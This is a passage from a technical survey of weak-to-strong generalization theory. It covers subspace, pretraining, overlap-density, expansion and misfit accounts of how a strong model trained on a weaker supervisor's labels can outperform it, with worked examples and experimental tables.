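One task might be scoring a reply's politeness and another its factual accuracy. For task k, the direction θ_k determines which feature of the reply matters, and the curve r_k converts the amount of that feature into a score. Each θ_k lies in a subspace V_k with only s dimensions. The strong model has learned the target task's subspace from pretraining, but not the direction within it. It has a group of neurons for each task, and those in the target group start out pointing in random directions within that subspace.

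Training repeats four steps:

1. The strong model generates an input, which nearly always lies in the target subspace.
2. The weak supervisor scores it.
3. The algorithm limits the score r to a narrow range and converts it to r × e^r.
4. It nudges each neuron's direction according to the converted score and rescales the direction to length 1.

Awano and Suzuki prove that after about s^(3/2) rounds, a constant fraction of the target neurons point almost exactly along the target direction. The number of rounds depends on the full dimension d only through constants and logarithms.

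To see why, let z be a neuron's overlap with the target direction. A random direction in s dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√s with any given one, so z starts near 1/√s instead of 1/√d. Each round then changes it, on average, to

z_next ≈ (1 + cη) × z

where η is the step size and c is a constant. This is compound growth, so z gets from 1/√s to nearly 1 in about (log s)/η rounds, and the number of samples depends mainly on how large η can safely be. Each input also pushes the neuron in irrelevant directions. If every input lay inside the subspace, there would be only s directions for this noise, and a step size of about 1/s would be small enough. Training would then take about s rounds.

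However, some inputs fall outside the subspace, and even one can push a neuron far off course. The proof controls these rare jumps with a step size of about 1/s^(3/2), which raises the number of rounds to s^(3/2). This is an upper bound, and the extra factor of √s may come from the method of proof.

The conversion in step 3 also matters because it speeds up growth. For the difficult reward curves in this theory, growth without the conversion is proportional to z^(p−1), where p is greater than 2. With p = 4 and z = 0.1, growth is proportional to 0.001 instead of 0.1. The conversion restores fast growth here because Awano and Suzuki assume that the target task's reward curve is symmetric around zero.

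Suppose that s = 100 and d = 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs 100^(3/2) = 1,000 weak labels. If it had to search the full space, it would need 10,000^(3/2) = 1,000,000. A fairer comparison is with the best possible method for inputs spread over all d dimensions, which needs about d = 10,000 samples, ten times as many as the student. With s = 1,000, the student would need about 32,000 labels, more than that minimum.

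### What the subspace theorem depends on

The low sample count holds only if the share of the inputs that falls outside the target subspace is small compared with 1/√s, so well below 10 percent in the example. Awano and Suzuki treat this condition as an idealization of a model that has learned the task in pretraining and generates relevant text when prompted. For the subspaces, they cite Beaglehole and colleagues, who extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts from large models.

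The supervisor must also be accurate, with errors in direction and in score of at most about 1/√s. In the example, this means an alignment of roughly 0.9 or better with the target direction. The supervisor has already done the part of the learning that needs the most samples, using true labels. With p = 4, the bound on its training is about d²s, or 10 billion samples.

In this theorem, the student surpasses its supervisor in the sense that it learns the target task while keeping what it knows about the others. This is useful, but PGR on the target task would not measure it. The theorem does not guarantee that the student will find the target direction more accurately than its supervisor did.

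In a simulation with d = 1,024, s = 128 and two related tasks, the target neurons with a favourable start reached an alignment of about 0.95 after 10,000 rounds. The other task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on true labels had not finished learning the target task after 20 million steps, and by then it had turned the other task's neurons towards the target.

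The weak-to-strong student outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on true labels, but the two methods used different inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, while the student got most of its inputs from the right 128. The supervisor's score approximates the true score for the target task, so true scores on the same restricted inputs should work at least as well. The benefit comes from the choice of inputs and the conversion of the scores, not from the supervisor's weakness.

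The proof also covers only the neurons' directions. A full reward model also needs weights that combine the neurons into a score, and Awano and Suzuki note that fitting those weights to the supervisor's output would drive the weights for all other tasks to zero. They suggest penalizing changes to the original weights but have not proved that this works.

### How much pretraining is needed

Yao and colleagues, who tracked student and probe accuracy during pretraining, also have a theory of how close to the concept a student must start. In their model, the correct label for an input x is f(v\*·x), where v\* is the true direction. The supervisor uses the same f with a wrong direction. The inputs vary most along one direction, and "pretraining" consists of finding that direction from unlabelled data by principal component analysis. How much this helps depends on how closely the direction matches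 v\*.

For concepts that show no simple linear or quadratic trend, a student that starts in a random direction makes no progress when the number of samples is proportional to d. This holds even with true labels, so such a student ends up worse than any informative supervisor. A student that starts close enough to v\* does make progress. Its expected squared distance from v\* after T steps is at most

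a^T × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − a^T) × (step-size term + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here a is slightly below 1 and τ is the smallest starting overlap that the theorem allows. The supervisor's bias is φ, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards v\*. As T increases, the influence of the starting point fades and the supervisor's bias sets a floor.

The theorem requires the student to start very close to the truth, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three example functions. Yao and colleagues regard this as a worst case, and in their simulations starting about 50 degrees away was close enough.

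A student that meets the theorem's condition may not need the weak labels to beat its supervisor. If the supervisor's direction lies outside the allowed region, the student was already closer to v\* before training. If the supervisor's direction lies inside, the definitions imply that its squared distance from v\* is at most φ²/μ², half of the bias term in the student's floor. In either case, the theorem shows that a good student remains good after weak training, but it doesn't show that the weak labels made the student better than its supervisor.

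The simulations have a similar problem. The supervisor's overlap with the truth is 0.5, so the students that start at 0.7 and 0.9 are already ahead. A more informative run starts a student at about 0.4, behind its supervisor, and with a suitable step size this student overtakes the supervisor. When training continues too long, the students' errors drift back towards the supervisor's.

Real language models appear to need only a modest amount of pretraining. With Pythia-6.9B, students failed to beat a 1-billion-parameter supervisor at roughly the first 15 of 154 checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are closely spaced early in training, so the fifteenth comes at step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3 percent of the way through. Yao and colleagues attribute the later plateau in student accuracy to errors in the weak labels, as their theory predicts. But probe accuracy also plateaued, so the representations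 may have stopped improving for these tasks.

The claim that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization applies to language models. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that it is unnecessary in simpler settings. Their student has no pretraining and no more capacity than its teacher, yet it outperforms the teacher when it trains on an intermediate number of the teacher's labels.

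### Predictions and assumptions

These theories assume most of what the salience account set out to explain. In each, the strong model already has either the concept itself, a small subspace that contains it, or a direction close to it. None of the theories explains why pretraining would supply this for sentiment or science questions but not for human preferences between chatbot replies. If weak training fails on a dataset, one can always conclude that the concept was missing, so the account is again open to the objection that it is circular.

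These theories do predict what happens once the concept is there. In the subspace theory, if the supervisor is equally accurate on two tasks, the task whose concept occupies fewer dimensions should need fewer weak labels. Researchers could test this by estimating s from the strong model's representations before weak training. Unsupervised fine-tuning on chat conversations helped Burns and colleagues with reward modelling, and Awano and Suzuki suggest this may be because it concentrated the strong model's inputs in the right subspace. If so, the same fine-tuning may also pull neurons for other tasks into that subspace, where weak training is more likely to overwrite them.

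The mixture theory predicts that refinement will help most when the supervisor's answers follow the right concept but are poor in content, and that longer prompts will make up for a worse supervisor. Yao and colleagues' theory predicts that a better supervisor won't make up for too little pretraining but will raise the plateau of a student with enough. Repeating the checkpoint experiment with supervisors of different quality would test the latter theory's prediction and help settle what causes the plateau.

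All of these predictions also assume that the supervisor's errors are small or do not point towards a rival concept. Human raters who prefer confident answers to correct ones would violate this assumption, even if the strong model had learned a lot about correctness in pretraining.

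## Overlap between easy and hard patterns in the data

In the salience account, good results come from what the strong model learned in pretraining. Shin and colleagues look instead at which patterns occur together in the examples the supervisor labels.

In film reviews, for example, a small model can learn the *easy pattern* that the word "terrible" usually marks a negative review. Sarcasm may be a *hard pattern*, which only a larger model can recognize. A review with the word and no sarcasm is an *easy-only point*, a sarcastic review without any telltale words is a *hard-only point*, and a review with both is an *overlap point*. The supervisor labels most easy-only and overlap points correctly because of the word, but its labels on hard-only points are little better than chance. The student trains on the correctly labelled overlap points, learns from them that this kind of sarcasm also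 goes with negative reviews, and can then classify the hard-only points. The share of overlap points in a dataset is its *overlap density*.

### An example with 1,000 reviews

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 5 percent of the reviews that contain the easy pattern and 50 percent of those that don't. It labels two datasets of 1,000 reviews each.

| Dataset | Easy-only | Overlap | Hard-only | Correct weak labels |
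|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 200 | 860 |
| B | 790 | 10 | 200 | 860 |

In both datasets, the supervisor mislabels 40 of the 800 reviews with the easy pattern and 100 of the other 200, so its accuracy is 86 percent. If the student learns the hard pattern from dataset A well enough that its error rate is 5 percent on hard-only reviews as well as on those with the easy pattern, its accuracy on similar reviews is 95 percent. With a ceiling of 98 percent, PGR is (95 − 86) / (98 − 86) = 0.75.

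The student may learn nothing new from dataset B. Among A's overlap points, the weak label agrees with the hard pattern about 285 times and disagrees about 15 times, a surplus of 270. Among the hard-only points, agreement is random, so the surplus is typically about 14 in either direction. That variation could easily hide the surplus from B's overlap points, which is only 9. The ceiling would hardly change, because true labels make the 200 hard-only reviews informative too. PGR could therefore fall from 0.75 to about zero with the same models, number of labels and supervisor accuracy.

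This explanation is incomplete because the easy pattern already predicts the label on an overlap point, so a student could fit the label without learning the hard pattern. Whether it learns both patterns depends on the student and how it trains.

### Expansion

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives one reason why a student might be unable to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" does, and otherwise gives no label. A student that counts words could fit these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words. Fitting them would be harder for a linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives texts with similar meanings similar representations, because two reviews that differ in one word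 have almost the same representation.

In the theory, every example has a *neighbourhood*, which here is the set of its paraphrases. For example, the rule mislabels a positive review because the review describes the villain as "horrible". Some paraphrases of the review contain "incredible" instead, and the rule labels them correctly. If the student usually gives paraphrases the same label, it must either correct the mistake or mislabel those paraphrases, and mislabelling them worsens its fit to the training labels.

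*Expansion* measures how many mistakes have such neighbours. Let B be the correctly labelled examples of one class and A the mislabelled ones. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every subset U that makes up more than a fraction q of B,

share of A that neighbours U > c × share of B that lies in U

With c = 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than 40 percent of the mislabelled ones. The theorem requires this only of subsets that some possible student would classify correctly and consistently. For a student that fits the weak labels well enough, it then gives

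student error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2) + inconsistency penalty

where α is the supervisor's error rate and the penalty grows with the share of examples whose neighbours receive a different label. Without expansion, the best general bound is the disagreement plus α. A student that corrected every mistake and made no new ones would disagree with its supervisor on a share α of the examples, so even with no penalty this bound guarantees an improvement only if c is above 2/3.

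Lang and colleagues measured expansion on IMDb film reviews. The table gives the worst student results from five training runs, with bounds from a tighter version of the theorem.

| True class | Measured c | Supervisor error | Bound on student error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. It also did much better than guessing on reviews with neither word, for which it had seen no labels. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two classes in one dataset. Computing c exactly is intractable, so the researchers looked for the worst case among a sample of trained classifiers, and the true values could be lower. Measuring c also requires true labels, to separate the supervisor's mistakes from its correct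 answers.

### What the overlap theorem proves

Shin and colleagues apply expansion to overlap by assuming that the mislabelled hard-only points have neighbours among the correctly labelled overlap points. For example, adding the word "terrible" to a sarcastic review that lacks it would produce such a neighbour.

Let ε₂ be the supervisor's error rate on hard-only points and u the share of those errors that the student corrects. The student's errors are the ones it fails to correct plus any new ones it makes. On a two-class task, its error rate on these points is therefore

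student error = disagreement with supervisor + ε₂ − 2ε₂u

The theorem guarantees a minimum for u:

u ≥ c × share of correctly labelled overlap points that the student gets right and treats consistently with their neighbours

In the example, the supervisor mislabels 100 hard-only reviews. If c is 0.9 and the student handles 95 percent of the correctly labelled overlap points in this way, it corrects at least 85 of those mistakes.

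The theorem's guarantee depends on how well the student handles the overlap points and how closely they are connected to the hard-only points, not on overlap density. It therefore shows how learning could pass from overlap points to hard-only points, but not that a higher density produces a larger gain. Shin and colleagues support that second claim with an argument about sample size. The student needs enough reliably labelled examples of the hard pattern, and only the overlap points supply them.

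### How gradient descent learns both patterns

*From Linear to Nonlinear* adds density to the theory by analyzing the training process. Each input has three patches, like parts of an image. Two contain signals that depend on the class, and the third contains noise. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies one filter to every patch and adds up the results. The hard signal for a class can appear as either a certain vector or its negative, so no single filter can use it, and the supervisor's accuracy on hard-only points is always 50 percent. The student has a second layer and units that respond only to positive inputs, so some units can learn the vector while others learn its negative.

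Each training step strengthens a signal according to how much more often it appears with correct labels than with incorrect ones. The labels on hard-only points roughly cancel out, so the overlap points are mainly what strengthen the hard signal. The outcome then depends on the amount of data.

When data are scarce, the student fits its training labels mainly by memorizing the noise in each example. Perhaps surprisingly, it can still learn the hard signal, because the overlap points keep contributing to it. Its test error is low if

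n × p² × s⁴ / (σ⁴ × d)

is above a certain constant, where n is the number of weak labels, p the overlap density, s the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. Below a similar constant, the error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only points. Halving the overlap density therefore quadruples the number of labels the student needs. Since n × p² equals the squared number of overlap points divided by n, the formula also implies that adding other examples to a fixed set of overlap points makes the hard signal harder to learn.

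When data are abundant, the student learns both signals before it memorizes much noise. At the right point in training, it predicts the true label even for training examples with wrong labels. If training continues, the student has little error left to correct on the correctly labelled examples, and the mislabelled hard-only points start to dominate the updates. In simulations the student then lost its advantage, but the paper does not prove this later decline.

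The simulated data were 40 percent easy-only, 30 percent overlap and 30 percent hard-only, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1 percent. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them and did about as well as the supervisor on new data. With 2,000 labels it outperformed the supervisor, and with 20,000 it became almost perfect before getting worse. The theorems require the overlap share to exceed the hard-only share by a large constant factor, but equal shares seem to be enough in practice.

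In one experiment, models had to say whether the two handwritten digits in a pair were both odd or both even. The researchers dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to a fiftieth of their normal brightness, so a pair with one bright and one dim digit was an overlap point. With 500 weak labels, the student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor. It scored 2.4 points above with 1,000 labels, 2.0 points above with 1,500, and less than a point above with 2,000 and 2,500. This matches the predicted rise and fall, but the standard deviation of student accuracy between runs was 1 to 4 points, so the fall in particular is uncertain. The mix of pairs stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of the amount of data rather than overlap density.

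### Detecting overlap points

Real examples don't come divided into easy and hard patterns. Shin and colleagues estimate the division in two steps:

1. Sort the examples by the supervisor's confidence and look for an abrupt change. Treat everything below it as hard-only, on the assumption that a supervisor without an easy pattern to go on is unsure.
2. Compare each remaining example's representation with those of the hard-only points and record the highest similarity. Look for an abrupt change in these scores as well. Examples above it count as overlap points, since they seem to share the hard pattern, and the rest count as easy-only.

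They prove that the similarity scores separate the two groups when the data come from simple bell-shaped clusters, and that this separation worsens as noise and the number of dimensions increase. In the experiments on real data, they used cosine similarity, which they chose after trying several alternatives.

The method requires no true labels, so it can be used on tasks where nobody can check the answers. But it assumes that the supervisor has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If the supervisor is confidently wrong about a whole class of examples, the method will count those examples as easy-only or overlap points. It will also usually count ambiguous examples that contain neither pattern as hard-only points.

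The appendix lists how many points of each kind the method found in each of 19 language datasets. These are the shares for seven of them:

| Dataset | Task | Easy-only | Overlap | Hard-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | Sentiment of product reviews | 15% | 77% | 8% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 6% | 72% | 22% |
| SciQ | Whether a science answer is correct | 17% | 46% | 37% |
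| HH-RLHF | Which chat reply people prefer | 6% | 40% | 55% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations of a text | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| ANLI-R2 | Whether one text implies another | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences mean the same | 36% | 13% | 51% |

The extremes are plausible, since single words reveal a lot about the sentiment of a review, while PAWS consists of sentence pairs chosen so that shared words are a poor guide to shared meaning. HH-RLHF has the third-highest share of hard-only points but ranks twelfth of 19 in overlap, so by this measure preference data are not unusually short of overlap points.

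### Tests on real data

For each language dataset, Shin and colleagues built training sets in which between 0 and 100 percent of the points were overlap points, then trained the student on the weak labels. The student's advantage over its supervisor generally grew as that share increased. They describe three regimes: with low overlap the student does worse than its supervisor, with medium overlap it does about as well or slightly better, and with high overlap it approaches the ceiling.

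These regimes are hard to refute because their definitions depend on both the number of overlap points and the accuracy of the detection method. If a student does badly despite a high measured density, one can always blame the detection. The salience account could be criticized as circular in a similar way.

A second set of tests used nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for learning from simple labelling rules. The supervisor was a statistical model that combined the rules' outputs, and the student was a small neural network. On many tasks, the student overtook the supervisor as the share of overlap points increased. The trend also appeared, with more noise, when the student was XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. It persisted when XGBoost trained on overlap points selected by a neural network, which suggests that overlap is at least partly a property of the data, not just of one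 model's representations.

On some of these datasets, though, the detection method was very unstable. Among 10,000 IMDb reviews, it found an average of 4,485 overlap points, with a standard deviation of 2,621 across random seeds. On the 19 language datasets, the standard deviation was never much more than 100.

### Label accuracy and training-set size

Datasets with a larger share of overlap points usually also have more accurate labels. In dataset A of the worked example, the supervisor labels 95 percent of the overlap points correctly but only 82 percent of the others. A student trained only on overlap points might therefore do better because its labels are more accurate, even if the overlap itself did not help.

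The same change in the share of overlap points can affect label quality quite differently across datasets. In HH-RLHF, hard-only points make up 90 percent of the non-overlap points, so a training set without overlap consists almost entirely of the examples on which the supervisor is least confident. In Amazon Polarity, hard-only points make up 35 percent of the non-overlap points.

The amount of data is another complication. The listed sizes match the smaller of the overlap and non-overlap groups, so the training sets within each dataset were apparently the same size, whatever their overlap share. Across datasets, the size ranged from about 350 examples for QuaRTz to nearly 2,400 for CosmosQA, with about 660 out of 5,000 for PAWS. Shin and colleagues note that when overlap points are scarce, a high overlap share leaves few examples to train on. Poor results in their low-overlap regime may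 come partly from too little data.

A better control would replace the overlap points with the same number of easy-only points, whose labels should be about as accurate. Shin and colleagues did this only with synthetic data, where they knew each point's type. Each input had 20 easy and 20 hard features, and the supervisor saw zeros in place of the hard ones. As the number of overlap points increased, the student improved most on hard-only test points. Adding easy-only points did not improve its accuracy there, although their labels were just as reliable, and adding hard-only points failed because their labels were noisy. This is the strongest evidence that overlap contributes something beyond clean labels. However, by design, the supervisor could not use the hard features at all, and the student had no pretrained knowledge of them.

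The researchers also used synthetic data to test the effect of mistakes in detecting overlap points. Mistakenly including hard-only points greatly reduced the benefit of adding data. Including easy-only points did little harm at first, but once they made up 30 percent or more of the supposed overlap points, performance dropped considerably because the student relied too heavily on the easy features. So students sometimes learn the easy pattern at the expense of the hard one, as one might expect when the easy pattern alone predicts most labels.

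None of these experiments explains why PGR varies across real datasets. Shin and colleagues changed the overlap share within each dataset but did not report whether datasets that started with more overlap had a higher PGR. Their appendix gives the counts needed for that comparison but shows accuracies only as graphs.

### Choosing where to collect data

If overlap density matters, developers could improve weak-to-strong training by collecting different data. Shin and colleagues propose an algorithm that repeatedly samples from several sources and estimates each one's overlap density. In every round it picks the source with the highest score:

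score = estimated overlap density + √(2 log T / times sampled)

where T is the total number of rounds. The second term favours sources the algorithm has rarely tried, so that an unlucky first sample doesn't rule one out. The expected shortfall from the best source's density shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

The researchers tested the algorithm by splitting each language dataset into two sources, one with 90 percent overlap points and the other with 10 percent. Over 25 rounds, the algorithm produced better students than random sampling on Amazon Polarity and DREAM, a reading-comprehension dataset, but the researchers caution that this won't always happen. They had created the two sources with the same detection method that the algorithm uses, which made the richer source easy for it to find. The improvement in the students is more informative, although the richer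 source probably also had more accurate labels.

### Keeping only confident labels

If cleaner labels were all that mattered, discarding the supervisor's least confident labels should help about as much as selecting overlap points. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached about 70 to 80 percent. The pattern was the same on language tasks and chess, even though the supervisors' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy.

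The overlap account can explain this. Keeping the most confident tenth of dataset A would remove the hard-only points, but if confidence doesn't distinguish overlap points from easy-only ones, it would also cut the overlap points from 300 to fewer than 40. With the error rates from that example, a supervisor with 60 percent accuracy would be labelling a dataset that is 78 percent hard-only points. Removing so many random labels could well be worth losing some overlap points.

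A simple trade-off between label quality and quantity would produce much the same result. Burns and colleagues discarded at least 80 percent of the data, while Shin and colleagues apparently gave every student in their comparisons the same number of examples. The failure of confidence filtering is therefore only weak evidence that label accuracy can't explain the benefit of overlap.

### Training on easy examples with correct labels

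Experiments on *easy-to-hard generalization* avoid label errors by training a model on easy examples with true labels and testing it on harder ones. The standard weak-to-strong experiment instead uses flawed labels, on training examples that resemble the test examples. A good result on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

Burns and colleagues tested whether training on easy chess puzzles helps models solve hard ones, using difficulty ratings based on how often people solve each puzzle. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300 and counted puzzles rated above 2,000 as hard. Fine-tuning improved performance on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

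For language tasks, the researchers defined an example's difficulty as the smallest model size at and above which every model got it right. They used ground-truth labels and the same number of training examples at every difficulty cutoff. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, though small models got worse once the examples became too difficult for them. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

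Unlike the overlap tests on real data, this experiment held both label accuracy and training-set size fixed, and the choice of examples still affected the result. This doesn't show that overlap was the reason, because harder examples could help in many other ways.

Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and used its answers to rank the questions in each dataset by difficulty. In preliminary results, students trained on the easiest 30 or 50 percent did very well on harder questions. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may make them easier for small models. If the ratings were noisy, some of the "easy" training examples were actually hard, which would make generalization look better than it was.

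More recent results are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the examples in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well many models performed on them. Generalization fell considerably as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of multi-step tasks such as planning. Most training methods improved the models' results on more complex instances, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. The exception was plain supervised fine-tuning, the usual method in weak-to-strong experiments.

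The ratings in these studies measure how often people or models fail on an example, so they provide little information about the patterns it contains. An easy example may be an overlap point with an obvious clue, or it may have nothing in common with the hard examples. To test the overlap account, researchers could train one copy of a strong model on overlap points and another on easy-only points, using true labels and sets of equal size and difficulty. If the account is correct, only the overlap points will improve accuracy on hard-only examples. If both sets improve it equally, the model probably learned the hard pattern in pretraining and needed only a description of the task.

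## Misfit: measuring the gain by how far student and supervisor disagree

A student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with some of the weak labels. Developers can measure this disagreement without true labels, so if it revealed the size of the improvement, they could measure weak-to-strong generalization even on tasks where people can't check the answers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the amount of disagreement does reveal the size of the improvement in one idealized setting.

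Their theorem concerns models that predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule, and it measures every error as an average squared difference. The *misfit* is the trained student's error against the weak labels. Under two assumptions,

student error ≤ weak error − misfit

where the student error and the weak error are relative to the truth. If the supervisor's error is 0.29 and the misfit is 0.25, for example, the student's error is at most 0.04. This is an error-structure explanation, since the student improves by leaving out the part of the supervisor's output that it can't reproduce.

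### The assumptions and the proof

The first assumption is that the set of functions the student can learn is *convex*, meaning that every weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear probes that output a plain number satisfy this, because the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. The second assumption is *realizability*, meaning that the true task is in the set. The supervisor can be any function. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels over the whole input distribution.

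The proof treats each function as a point in space. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions' outputs, and a dot between two differences means their average product over all inputs. T is the true function, W is the supervisor and S is the trained student.

1. The learnable functions form a convex region. Realizability puts T inside it, while W may lie outside.
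2. Training finds the point in the region that is closest to W. This point is S, the *projection* of W onto the region.
3. Take a small step from S towards T, covering a fraction t of the way. Convexity keeps the new point inside the region, so it can't be closer to W than S is.
4. The squared distance from W to the new point is |S − W|² + 2t(T − S)·(S − W) + t²|T − S|². This has to be at least |S − W|² however small t is, so (T − S)·(S − W) can't be negative.
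5. The supervisor's error is |T − W|² = |T − S|² + |S − W|² + 2(T − S)·(S − W). Since the last term is zero or positive, the weak error is at least the student error plus the misfit.

The angle at S between the lines to T and W is at least 90 degrees. For a linear probe, the region is flat, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the gain (weak error minus student error) then equals the misfit.

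### Three cases with two features

Suppose a scoring rule for chatbot replies is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated, standardized features, accuracy and politeness. The pair (0.8, 0.5) means a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on politeness. The average squared difference between two rules' scores is then the squared distance between their pairs of weights.

| Features the student can use | Truth | Supervisor | Trained student | Weak error | Misfit | Student error |
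|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, 0) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Both | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy only | (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 |

In the first case, only accuracy should count, but the supervisor also rewards politeness. The student can't represent politeness, so it can't copy that mistake. It does copy the supervisor's slightly low weight on accuracy, which leaves an error of 0.04. A student trained on true labels would have no error, so this one has closed 0.25/0.29, or 86 percent, of the gap.

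When the student can use both features, it reproduces the supervisor's rule exactly, so it gains nothing. Being able to represent the truth doesn't help, because the student can represent the supervisor's mistake just as easily.

In the last case the task is to score politeness, and the supervisor's scores are almost right. The student can use only accuracy, so the best it can do is give every reply the same score. Its misfit is the largest of the three cases, but it scores politeness far worse than its supervisor does.

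### Realizability as the hidden premise

The student that can't represent politeness violates realizability. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact formula that doesn't need this assumption. For a student that projects the weak labels onto a flat region, it comes to

gain = misfit − 2 × (T_out · W_out)

where T_out and W_out are the parts of the truth and of the supervisor's output that the student can't express. In the politeness case, the gain is 0.81 − 2 × (1 × 0.9) = −0.99. Under realizability T_out is zero, so the gain equals the misfit. They are also equal if T_out and W_out are uncorrelated, because the part of the weak labels that the student ignores then tells it nothing about the truth.

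Li and Cai also have an example in which the student is stronger than its supervisor by the usual test. This avoids the objection that a student which can't represent the task at all is not a strong model. There are three uncorrelated features, and the student can use only the first two. The true rule is (0.5, 0, 1) and the supervisor's rule is (2, 1, 1), which has an error of 3.25. The student would reach an error of 1 with true labels, but with weak labels its error is 4.25, worse than the supervisor's.

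If the truth is (−0.5, 0, −1) instead, the same supervisor has an error of 11.25 and the same student an error of 8.25. The misfit is 1 in both situations, but the gain is 3 here and −1 in the other. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both, so a developer can't tell which situation applies from unlabelled data, however much they have. They need some true labels, and Li and Cai calculate that the number needed grows as the gain gets closer to zero.

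Disagreement is therefore a reliable sign of improvement only if the student can express the truth, or at least everything the supervisor gets right about it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that a larger misfit means a larger improvement, which is correct only under that condition.

The condition is close to the central claim of the salience account, and the misfit theorem assumes it without explaining when it holds. The theorem also requires that the student be unable to express some of the supervisor's mistakes. It is cruder than the salience account in one respect, because it treats every function as either learnable or not, so a mistake the student could learn only with difficulty counts the same as one it would learn easily.

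### Synthetic experiments and the reversed case

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks. A random five-layer network turned eight input numbers into 16 features, and each task was a random weighted sum of those features. The supervisor had a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one, and both learned their own features from ten practice tasks with 2,000 examples each. The researchers then froze the learned features and, for each of 100 new tasks, fitted the supervisor's final linear layer to true labels and the student's to the supervisor's labels.

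The gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. In one version of the experiment, the student had the true features, so realizability held, and the linear layer made the region flat. Equality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked. The match is more informative in the versions where the student had only approximate features, because it suggests that the student was missing little of what the supervisor had right.

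The researchers then swapped the two networks, so that the eight-layer model supervised the two-layer one. The plot of gain against misfit became its mirror image, and the misfit now measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor. Li and Cai's formula explains why. If the supervisor is nearly perfect, W_out is nearly the same as T_out, and the misfit consists almost entirely of the part of the truth that the student can't express. The gain is then about the misfit minus twice the misfit, which is a loss equal to the misfit.

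The same reversal occurred without a swap when Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the small network learned better features than the large one, so the nominally strong student did worse than its supervisor. The researchers conclude that representation quality, not size, should determine which model counts as strong. The earliest Pythia-6.9B checkpoints fit this view, since they failed to beat a much smaller supervisor.

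### Choosing a student by its misfit

To test this on real data, the group used three datasets of molecular properties. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on descriptions of molecules. The supervisors were eight two-layer models of different widths, with much less pretraining. Each supervisor trained its own copy of the student's linear layer.

The theorem suggests a rule for choosing among the resulting students, which is to take the one with the lowest value of weak error minus misfit. These are the results for Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fats, averaged over three ways of splitting the data:

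| Width of supervisor | Weak error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The rule picks the best student and ranks the others in nearly the right order. But the basic form of the theorem gives an upper limit of 0.90 for the best student's error, and the actual error is 1.07. All eight students' errors exceed the limits the theorem gives.

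The limits fail more badly on the other two datasets. On ESOL, the rule again picks the best student, but it predicts an error of −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the true error is 1.39. On FreeSolv, it picks a student with an error of 5.00, the fourth lowest of the eight.

A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for such discrepancies. If a student would still have a small error ε after training on true labels, and only n weak labels are available, the limit rises by terms proportional to √ε and 1/n^(1/4). Both terms can be large in practice. An ε of 0.01 adds 0.1 before any constants, and halving the 1/n^(1/4) term takes sixteen times as many labels.

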